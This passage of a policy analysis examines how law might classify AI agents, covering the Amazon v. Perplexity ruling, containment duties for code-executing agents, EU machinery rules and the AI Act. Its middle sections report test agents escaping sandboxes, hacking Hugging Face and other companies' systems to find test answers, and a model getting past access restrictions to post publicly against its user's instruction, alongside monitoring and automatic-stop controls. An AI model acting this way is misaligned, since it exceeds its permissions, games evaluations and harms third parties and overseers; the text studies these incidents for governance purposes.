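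The ruling is narrow. The court assessed only who was likely to win on the evidence so far and interpreted only the word "access" in the two statutes. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Tort claims, which cover wrongs other than breach of contract, remain open. According to a footnote, Amazon can also still regulate access through its terms of service for users. That could shift the legal risk to the manager, who agreed to those terms, perhaps without reading them.

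Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, and the court refused on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's servers showed to be false. The August ruling depended on what those servers do, so the accusation could change the outcome if it concerns their contact with Amazon. No court appears to have ruled on the accusation yet.

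Amazon has also continued to block agents by technical means. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, and customers who sent Muse to its site saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. It plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had denied Amazon a particular legal tool against Perplexity but had not required it to let agents in.

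### If the agent runs on the provider's servers

Some agents work in a browser on their developer's computers. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, uses a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. It could click the same buttons in the same Amazon account as Comet, but the requests would come from OpenAI's machine.

| Arrangement | Computer that contacts Amazon | Amazon account | Likely position under the CFAA |
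|---|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant | The user's | The user's | The user has access, and Perplexity does not |
| Hosted browser | The developer's | The user's | Undecided, with more risk for the developer |
| Perplexity's earlier "Buy with Pro" tool, as Amazon describes it | Presumably Perplexity's | One that Perplexity manages | Probably the hardest to defend |

The last row comes from allegations in Amazon's complaint, which Retail Insight Network summarises. Perplexity could hardly argue that a customer was using their own account in the situation that row describes.

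A hosted agent would probably fare worse than Comet, because the first fact the court relied on would not apply to it. Cooley says agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay carry more risk, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections to other companies' servers. The developer could still argue that a hosted browser is also a tool that follows a user's instructions.

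Older cases differ on whether a company is responsible for what customers do through its technology. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman cites *Cablevision*, in which a court held that customers of a remote video recorder made the copies because they pressed the button, even though the company ran the machines. He contrasts it with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster won against a company that had supplied software to ticket brokers and, as Goldman understands the facts, relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each developer does, and fears inconsistent results and high legal costs.

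This distinction is finer than one between an API and a GUI, since both agents operate the same screen. As in *Aereo*, the result may depend on whether a judge looks at how the technology works or at what the customer receives. An agent that runs on the customer's computer is safer under the CFAA, but it is often harder for a website to identify because its requests look like the customer's own. ChatGPT Agent has the legally riskier design, yet it was the only one of 30 agents in the earlier survey that cryptographically signed its requests.

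Where the browser runs does affect security in at least one way. A hosted browser has to be logged in to the customer's account, which gives anyone who breaks into the developer's systems another way to reach that account. A regulator could address that risk with rules on how developers store passwords and login sessions, without deciding who "accesses" what.

### Who should be able to refuse

Amazon's security objections to Muse include claims that it does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says it keeps those details in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports a lawsuit by Comet users over whether the browser's setting for access to browsing history works. These allegations are unproven, but a law could directly require agents to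 identify themselves, store login details safely and have working privacy settings.

Such requirements would not satisfy Amazon, which says in a statement that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a service's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants that have agreed. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app finds its own customers for a restaurant's meals, while Comet works in an account that Amazon has already given the customer. A closer comparison might be a manager sending an assistant to the shop. Still, a company that sends millions of assistants imposes costs that one manager does not, and Amazon says it has spent heavily on tracking and blocking Comet.

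The most persuasive reason to give an app's operator some say over agents is to protect people other than the user. A WeChat conversation contains messages from friends who never agreed to let an agent send their messages to ByteDance's servers, and the phone's owner can't agree for them. Website operators also need to be able to cut off an attack immediately. Goldman accepts this need but warns that operators will claim more control than it justifies.

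Commercial rivalry makes that warning more pressing. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a tool, "Buy For Me", that lets customers buy other brands in its app. Amazon also complains that outside agents skip the personalised parts of its shop. Perplexity says Amazon mainly wants to show people advertisements. Dual authorisation would let Amazon exclude Perplexity's agent for commercial reasons while citing security, much as banks can use security checks against budgeting apps.

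Removing an app's power to refuse agents gives more power to whoever runs the agent. ByteDance owns the Douyin shopping service, and its phone could direct the manager there to buy the thermostat. Some Chinese commentators want competition law to prevent this, and clause 7(e) of T/SIA 050 requires agents to let users choose between apps of the same type. A balanced rule would need to limit both an app's reasons for refusing an agent and the agent's freedom to favour its owner's services. Requiring agents to identify themselves without limiting refusals would only make them easier to block.

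Restrictions aimed at agents could harm disabled people. An app that refuses to run while an accessibility service is on would shut out a blind customer's screen reader along with the agent. Clause 8(c) is meant to avoid this by reserving the service for people who need it, but the operating system would have to identify them. It could require proof of a disability, which many people would rather keep private. If it took users at their word instead, anyone could turn the service on for an agent. Nobody appears to have measured how often blocks on agents affect disabled people.

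Agents can also be assistive tools, and clause 3.1 lists them among the means of making content accessible. The blind customer in the Domino's case could not order a pizza with his screen reader, but an agent that interprets screenshots might have ordered it for him. Under dual authorisation, Domino's could have refused to let the agent use its website. Under the payment ban in T/SIA 065, the agent would have filled his basket and then left him at a checkout page he might not be able to read. Clause 6(b) of the April standard requires login pages to work with screen readers, and a law that makes people confirm their own payments would need to require the same of payment pages.

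## Code execution and the duty to contain it

The disputes over shopping agents concerned software that operates a screen. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is harder to place in a legal category, because its code can operate any of the other interfaces. A regulator who knows only that an agent executes code knows little about what it can change, which depends on what its programs can reach from the computer they run on.

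Suppose the facilities manager's agent writes a ten-line program that sends "off" to every boiler on a list. On a computer with no network connection, the program produces an error message. With a connection but no password, it can find the controllers, but a well-configured controller will reject the command. If the agent also finds the campus password in a file on the same computer, the program turns off forty boilers. The same code has different effects in these cases because the network, credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) and files within its reach differ.

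The category also has no clear boundary. A database query is a short program, and a single query can delete every customer record, but most people would say the agent that sends it is using an API. Chen and colleagues' agent uses Python code even for its clicks.

### How to contain a program

Developers usually run an agent's code in a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its own as virtual computers, separated from other systems, that limit both the programs a model can run and the effects those programs have elsewhere. A fuller set of measures for the boiler program might look like this:

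| Measure | For the boiler program | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | It runs against a simulated controller first | Whether a harmless test program can change anything outside |
| Network limits | It can contact one boiler and nothing else | Whether requests to other addresses fail |
| Limited credentials | Its key works for one boiler and expires tonight | What each key permits, and for how long |
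| Records | Separate software stores every command | Whether the agent can edit the record |
| A means of stopping the job | The manager can halt it from another computer | How many seconds pass between the order and the halt |

An inspector can do all of these checks without predicting what the language model will do. That makes containment attractive as a legal duty, because the same agent may take a different path each time it does a task. In 2026, however, several leading developers found that their containment had failed.

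### Test agents that reached real systems

OpenAI's July incident began with a test of hacking skill in which models had to find and exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had designed its controls to keep the agents off the internet and, in most settings, apart from one another, but the agents got past both. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents left their sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack.

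The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Records are of limited use if nobody has a duty to act on them. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand its importance.

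OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists the changes: stronger isolation for untrusted code, stricter network limits, fewer standing privileges and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable. The company also began training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

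These changes were not enough. On 20 September, an agent that should have had no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot while working on a search task. Kahn reports that OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions and paused training for a second time. By then it had also disclosed dozens of other unauthorised actions from before the July crackdown, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

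Other companies had similar incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own past tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations, according to *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. Google publicly stressed the importance of training models "to behave responsibly", as quoted in *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (i24NEWS, 2026). Meta had disclosed an incident in August, which it also attributed to an outside tester's misconfiguration.

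A duty to check containment could prevent simpler failures, such as a misconfigured sandbox, but passing the check would not prove that the sandbox will hold against a capable model. Google's test environment was misconfigured, and someone who had tried to reach the internet from it before the test began might well have found the mistake. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents still got out through flaws that nobody had known about.

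The incidents are a poor guide to how often customers' agents break out. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its July tests, and it later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI had also not switched on monitoring of the models' written reasoning for these tests, which would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Both findings come from OpenAI's own analysis, but they suggest that a legal duty should not rely on isolation alone.

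### OpenAI's new limits

In October OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. They now search a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). Removing web tasks would have left the models without practice for the work they will do later. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers before training resumed, and that the models still found some ways through.

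OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the period from training to public release. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research models run in a restricted sandbox within a virtual machine, on a network cut off from the internet. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

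The automatic stop addresses a weakness that the September incident exposed. Monitoring detected the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the job ran for hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also halts if that system fails.

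A statute could copy the 35-second limit, since an inspector can measure it with a stopwatch. But the acceptable delay depends on what the program can reach. Knight Capital's faulty software built up unwanted positions at about $2.5 million per second, so a 35-second delay would have added nearly $90 million to those positions. The same delay is unlikely to matter for an agent reorganising files in a sandbox.

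OpenAI relaxes the isolation once its employees start using a model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. The model must first pass tests of its behaviour and of how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Once the isolation is relaxed, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, automatic checks of risky actions, and monitoring. A law requiring full isolation for all code execution would forbid this stage and most uses of coding assistants, which need access to the code they work on.

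### What could trigger the duty

A legal duty of containment needs a trigger. It could apply to any software that can run code, to software with unrestricted network access, or to software that can reach systems of a certain importance. Each gives different results for a spreadsheet macro that adds up heating bills, a coding assistant that edits and tests a company's software, and a research agent that runs experiments for days in a laboratory's sandbox:

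| Trigger | Spreadsheet macro | Coding assistant | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can run code | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Has unrestricted network access | Covered if the office computer lets macros go online freely | Covered on an ordinary laptop, but not in an offline sandbox | Not covered if the laboratory has cut it off |
| Can reach important systems | Not covered, unless the workbook also controls something like a hospital's heating | Covered if it can change software in live use | Not covered if the sandbox contains only experiments |

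The ability to run code is easy to establish, but a rule based on it would also cover a macro that needs no more containment than a calculator. Limiting the rule to AI agents would exclude a macro that an accountant recorded but cover an agent that wrote the same macro, even though the macro could do the same harm in both cases.

*Unrestricted network access* tracks the danger more closely, but a trigger based on the operator's settings would have missed the most serious incident, because OpenAI had meant to keep its July agents offline. A trigger based on what an agent can actually reach would have covered them, but OpenAI could not have known this until they got out. An operator who restricts the network would also be exempt from the rule, so nobody would have to check that the restriction works. Network limits make more sense as a requirement of the duty than as a test for whether it applies.

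A rule based on *access to important systems* would exclude the ordinary macro and cover the coding assistant when a mistake could affect customers. The legislature would have to define which systems are important, and a computer that seems unimportant may be connected to one that is. The research agent's sandbox is supposed to contain nothing worth protecting, so the rule would cover that agent only if it also counted systems the agent could reach if a barrier failed, which depends partly on the model's ability.

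Osmond and Jego object to using a model's ability as the test. They argue that a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller one is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can write to a database. They are right that access matters, but ability affects whether limits on access will hold. OpenAI describes a model that developed an improvement to a public benchmark for training small language models. Its user had told it to post the result only on the company's internal messaging system. It followed the benchmark's instructions instead, spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access that had made earlier models give up, and posted the result publicly.

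OpenAI's own rules consider both tool use and capability. Since the July incident, it has required monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement excludes the macro and covers the research agent whether or not its sandbox is supposed to be offline. It would be hard to put into law, however, because OpenAI sets the capability threshold relative to one of its own products. It also excludes the older model with access to a live database.

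### Should the duty be specific to code?

The best argument for a code-specific duty is that regulators can test containment. They may struggle to decide whether an agent is "robust", the word the EU AI Act uses, but they can check whether a key has expired or a blocked address is reachable. Code also lets an agent act in ways its designers did not list. A developer can't review every program an agent might write the way they could review twenty permitted API requests, so they have to restrict the environment where those programs run.

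The duty would also apply before anyone outside suffers harm, unlike a lawsuit under the American computer-access statute. Existing obligations only partly cover this duty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, is a voluntary commitment, though the EU AI Act requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind, according to Fortune (2026). A company can have such a policy and still run a test in a badly configured sandbox. In the United States, legislators stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the summer's incidents (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

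The main objection to a duty triggered by code execution is that it would apply to nearly all capable agents, from a bookkeeping assistant to a laboratory's strongest model. Most can already run code or open a terminal, and many choose the command line whenever it is quicker. Small companies could not afford to offer the bookkeeping assistant if legislators set the requirements for the laboratory, and the laboratory would have almost nothing to do if they set them for the assistant. Developers could also replace free-form code with a long menu of flexible commands and argue that their agents no longer execute code, although the commands could do the same damage.

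The objection is persuasive against using code execution as a trigger, but much weaker against including code-specific requirements in a broader duty. A law could require operators to limit the harm an agent can do to important systems, and specify sandboxes, network limits and expiring keys for agents that run code. These requirements could become stricter as the model becomes more capable or gains more access, so the bookkeeping assistant might need only a restricted key and a backup.

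Fixed requirements can still give false confidence, as OpenAI's tested sandbox did. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it will be difficult to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those. They would suit a laboratory with a research agent better than an office with a macro, because qualified people have to write and examine each one.

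### Who has to contain the agent

Google's and Meta's incidents involved outside testers, so a duty on the model's developer alone might have missed the company that set up the sandbox. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. This reflects who controls what better than a duty on one party would, although it also spares the developer from sole responsibility.

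The duty to contain code execution matters most for open-weight models. Osmond and Jego give the example of a company that downloads such a model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The original developer cannot limit that connection or stop the job. If the boiler program runs on an open-weight model, the manager's company would have to provide the sandbox and a way to stop the program, and the building's owner would have to make sure that the password for forty boilers is not left in a file.

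## Robots and other machines

The case for a separate legal category is strongest for the one action interface of the four that lets agents move machines. A machine can cause an injury that cannot be undone, such as a crushed hand, whereas a bank can return a payment and a backup can restore a deleted file. The injured person may be a colleague or a passer-by who never agreed to deal with an agent. A service can refuse an agent's API call or lock its account, but no third party has to approve a robot arm's movement before it hits someone.

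Machines are also an easier category to apply than code execution, because an inspector can usually see whether something moves. Legislators could build on European product-safety law, which already sets out how to assess machines and lets authorities take dangerous ones off the market.

### How a robot arm gets its CE mark

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a robot arm that packs boxes beside warehouse workers. A machine-learning camera system stops the arm when someone comes too close. From 20 January 2027, the manufacturer must follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive.

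The manufacturer first defines the arm's intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a worker reaching in to free a jammed box. It then lists the hazards, such as the arm trapping a hand or dropping a box on a foot, and estimates each risk from the severity of the injury and its probability. If the arm's behaviour will change as it learns, the manufacturer must also consider the hazards it can foresee from those changes.

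*Risk reduction* follows a fixed order. The manufacturer should first try to remove the hazard through design, perhaps by making the arm too weak to crush a finger. If a risk remains, the manufacturer adds protection, such as a fence or the camera system. Warnings and training come last. The arm also needs an emergency stop, but only as a backup to the other safeguards. A machine that learns must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and its safety software must keep data on its safety-related decisions for a year.

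A *standard* can make these duties measurable, for instance by limiting how hard a robot arm may press against a person's hand. As in accessibility law, a manufacturer that follows an officially cited standard is presumed to conform.

Who carries out the *assessment* depends on the kind of machine:

| Category | Examples | Who assesses the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Most machines | An ordinary conveyor belt | The manufacturer |
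| Annex I, Part B | Chainsaws, some metal presses, devices that lift people where they could fall more than 3 metres | The manufacturer, if it follows standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise an independent body |
| Annex I, Part A | Vehicle servicing lifts, safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | An independent body |

Most machines therefore reach the market without outside inspection, which weakens the argument that product-safety law already provides inspectors for robots. An independent body would probably have to assess the packing arm, but only its camera system. The manufacturer might dispute even that if the camera's model stops learning before sale, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving".

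Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration that the arm complies, taking legal responsibility for its compliance, and attaches the CE marking. If an independent body took part, its number appears beside the marking. The manufacturer must keep the technical file for at least ten years. Authorities can request source code in the file if they give reasons and need the code to check compliance. The CFTC sought a similar power over trading software.

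### Two EU laws for one robot

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, had a separate rule for classifying AI systems in products as high-risk. The system had to be a safety component of a product covered by listed EU laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws had to require an outside assessment. The packing arm's camera system would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

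The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division of duties. The AI Act still determines whether AI in a machine is high-risk, but the technical requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add these requirements by delegated act, and they must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as human oversight and incident reporting. KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

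| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to its separate list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to other listed products, such as toys, and the Commission's new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

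*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the arm must still meet the general safety requirements. Its manufacturer can rely on standards made under the AI Act until machinery has AI standards of its own.

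Oddly, the AI Act's technical requirements will apply directly to high-risk AI in a toy robot but not in an industrial robot. For products still under the Act, Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that high-risk AI does not by itself require an outside assessment if the product's own law lets the manufacturer do its own assessment against standards.

The Omnibus also clarified what counts as a safety component. Suppose a language model decides which items the arm packs together. Its purpose is automation, which the European Union does not regard as a safety function, but the model could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. If the danger is the moving arm, the manufacturer can reasonably answer that the camera system protects workers whatever the model decides. But the camera won't prevent an injury if the model has the arm pack bleach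 and acid in the same box and both bottles leak.

### Authorising a vehicle for certain roads

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates more than product design. It lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without needing a person to watch it and be ready to intervene. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, so a car might be allowed to do so on motorways in daylight but not through a town. An authorised vehicle must also have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself.

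*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is not criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself. Responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer, and an Act of 2018 also protects the user from civil claims. The paper suggests insurance for AI agents on the same model. The insurer would pay the victim promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim would not have to find out which piece of software failed.

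A similar authorisation for the packing arm might allow it to pack closed boxes of up to 10 kilograms in a marked area of a warehouse. Using it in a hospital would require another approval, even with the same hardware and interface. This approach suits a general-purpose robot, whose danger depends heavily on where it works. But it would be expensive, because a regulator would have to examine far more combinations of robot and workplace than there are self-driving cars on sale.

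The Act's special rules apply to a machine only if it is a vehicle and no human is supervising it. A car with a human driver is just as heavy and fast, and can also run someone over, but it needs no authorisation of this kind.

### Four ways to start a press

In some factories, a worker loads a metal press by hand. An agent could start the press by calling the factory's API, clicking a button in the control software, running a script, or pressing the start button with a robot's finger. The press would close with the same force in each case.

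The Machinery Regulation covers the press in all four cases because the press has a powered moving part. The regulation also puts presses of this type in Part B if their moving parts can travel more than 6 millimetres and move faster than 30 millimetres per second. These limits describe a danger to fingers that exists however the press receives its command. A rule that applied only to embodied agents would not cover three of the four cases, even though the press could crush the worker's hand in each of them.

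An agent can also cause physical harm by stopping a machine. If it uses a building's API to turn off the heating in freezing weather, or the fans that clear exhaust fumes from an underground car park, an emergency stop won't help. The European Union does not require an emergency stop where it would not reduce the risk, but most of its machinery rules concern parts that move when they should not. A law on physical harm by agents would therefore need to require that some machines be kept running, as well as that others be stopped.

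The category also includes machines that act by moving but are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as slow toy robots. EU law deals with such cases partly by considering the product's purpose. The Machinery Regulation excludes most household appliances if other laws on electrical products cover them, and more specific laws, such as those on toys, take precedence over it where they cover the same risks. It also excludes machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories, so two similar robot arms can fall under different laws because they were built for different purposes.

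These exclusions mainly divide the work between different product laws, and they don't mean that the products are safe. When the Commission decides which machines need stricter assessment, it considers the probability and severity of harm, including whether it is reversible, how many people it could affect and whether they could avoid it. None of these criteria depends on how an agent sends its commands. A regulator could use much the same criteria for an agent that deletes hospital records.

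Machinery law normally requires a machine to have a moving part, a condition that resembles an interface category. But this condition describes the thing that may hurt someone, not the channel through which the agent acts. It is often unclear whether that channel is a machine. In Berman and colleagues' tests, language models sometimes directly set the forces in a robot's motors and sometimes sent commands such as "forward" and "turn" to a separate controller trained to walk. Sending such commands closely resembles making an API call to a lift. If embodied agents had heavier duties, a developer could argue that its agent only sends API requests and that the robot does the moving.

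### A robot as one of an agent's tools

Such arguments will matter more as general-purpose models get better at controlling robots. In the July 2026 tests by Berman and colleagues, no model got a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up after a fall. By November, Artificial Analysis was testing models on practical tasks with a simulation of the same robot. It had previewed its tests with real robot arms a month earlier.

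Recent results suggest that robots are improving rapidly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares results from many robot tests and ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

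Specialised systems still have advantages. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a simulated contest in which four leading general-purpose models did better than specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space. All four trailed a specialised system at more complex handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles. If the pot held hot soup, that mistake could burn someone even if the robot moved slowly and gently.

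Success rates also don't show how dangerous the failures are. Suppose a humanoid on a car production line tries to pack 500 parts in a shift and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. It will fail about 25 times. A safety assessor would need to know what happened each time, because the robot could have left a part harmlessly in its tray or dropped it on someone's foot.

AI models can be too slow to control a robot safely, which is a reason to put some safeguards in the machine itself. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control of a legged robot requires about 83 commands per second, while the models they tested could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. An arm moving at one metre per second would travel at least 2.5 metres between commands. A separate, faster system therefore has to stop the arm when a hand gets in the way. An assessor can test that system on its own, as with a sandbox.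 Isola expects developers to overcome the delays but warns that a general agent may control a robot less reliably than established robotic systems do, which matters most where safety is critical.

General-purpose agents fit less easily into the earlier stages of the assessment. The Machinery Regulation defines a machine as parts joined "for a specific application", and the manufacturer assesses the risks of the machine's intended use. A humanoid robot that takes instructions from a general-purpose agent may pack boxes in the morning and carry soup in the afternoon. Its manufacturer could define the intended use narrowly and block all other uses, which would remove much of the robot's value, or define it so broadly that the risk assessment became vague. Authorisation for particular conditions, as in Britain, would handle this variety of uses better than a single assessment before sale.

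It is also unclear who would be responsible if the warehouse bought the packing arm first and connected an agent to it a year later. The European Union requires the manufacturer to design the arm so that connecting another device, even remotely, does not create a hazardous situation. But the warehouse would take on the manufacturer's duties if it made a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards that alter the safety controls or extra measures to keep the arm stable or strong.

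Connecting an agent would often require neither. The original manufacturer would then remain responsible for the arm's design. The agent's developer would normally have no duties under the Machinery Regulation, even though the developer may be best placed to stop the agent from packing bleach with acid.

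## What current AI rules use to classify agents

Machinery law regulates the robot and can leave the agent's developer without duties. AI laws and policies address the agent more directly, so their drafters must decide which agents need stricter rules. As of late 2026, the main schemes classify agents by their purpose, how much harm they could do in their sector, which decisions they make alone, or whose platform they use. None uses the action interface as a general way to classify agents, although it appears in some of their detailed provisions and one American bill comes close to making it a trigger for stricter rules.

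### What the agent is for

The EU AI Act is binding law, but it does not define agents. The European Commission writes on its guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are "not a separate category of AI", because the Act's existing definitions cover them. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A timer that turns the heating off at six o'clock does not infer how to generate outputs, so it falls outside this definition. The definition covers the facilities manager's agent whether the agent uses an API, a screen, a script or a robot arm.

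Meeting the definition brings few duties. The demanding ones, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, apply to *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, though there is a separate route for machines and other regulated products. One listed use is as a safety component in the supply of heating. An agent that keeps the pressure in a city's heating network within safe limits would therefore probably be high-risk, but one that switches off an office's boilers would not.

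Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that an agent's duties depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Their examples include:

| Agent | Typical actions | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs and ranks candidates | High-risk |
| Accounting | Checks invoices and triggers payments | High-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
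| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Transparency duties |

The rules are strictest for the recruitment agent, although it may do little more than read files and write a list. The accounting agent could send a million euros to the wrong supplier, and the coding agent could take down a company's website. Annex III is mostly about people's rights, so it is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. Other EU laws cover some of that damage. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act may apply if the coding agent's work ends up in a digital product.

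The transparency duties have applied since August 2026 to agents meant to interact with people or generate content. Whether people must be told they are dealing with an AI can depend on the channel the agent uses, apparently by accident. If the manager's agent emails a heating engineer, the engineer should be able to tell that it is an AI. If the agent fills in the engineer's online booking form instead, it is interacting with a website, so the duty to inform people probably doesn't apply.

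The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer to classifying agents by action interface. According to the Commission, a model's use of tools can be decisive when regulators designate it as a systemic risk. This criterion covers tool use in general and does not distinguish between APIs and screens. A draft cybersecurity standard is more specific and identifies open-ended code execution as a risk, according to Nannini and colleagues, who worked from drafts dated January 2026. If the final standard keeps this, the interface will affect what the duty requires for high-risk agents that run code.

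### Can a general agent have an intended purpose?

Nannini and colleagues regard the Act's neutral definition as a deliberate choice that covers agents in principle. However, they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts after release in ways that nobody can trace. They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of what the agent does, which systems and data it uses, and whom it affects.

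*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the Act ill-suited to agents. It starts from a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

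Running a shop is not one of the eight areas in Annex III, so this agent would probably not have been high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that the Act tacitly treats an AI system as having clear boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk and an identifiable party responsible for each part. An agent that adapts and uses other companies' tools fits none of these assumptions well. An interface category would not have helped with the vending machine, though, because customers could have talked Claude into discounts whichever interface it used to set prices.

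Osmond and Jego criticize the concept of "intended purpose" itself. They argue that a developer cannot foresee an agent's intermediate actions because the agent works out its own steps as it goes. This overstates the problem, since a developer who gives an agent a payment tool can foresee payments without knowing the order of the steps. But purposes can also change during ordinary use. Suppose the manager asks the same general-purpose agent to rank 80 applicants for a caretaker's job. Recruitment is on the Annex III list. If the developer had not intended that use, the Act can treat the manager's company as the provider of a high-risk system, because the company changed the system's purpose. A single typed request could be enough to give the company a provider's duties once those duties start to apply in December 2027.

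### Who makes the decision

Three Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued *Implementation Opinions* on agents on 8 May 2026. The Opinions, which are a policy document and not a statute, define agents as systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the lawyer Wang Xinrui reads them as support for a 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy and expects legislation on specific risks to follow.

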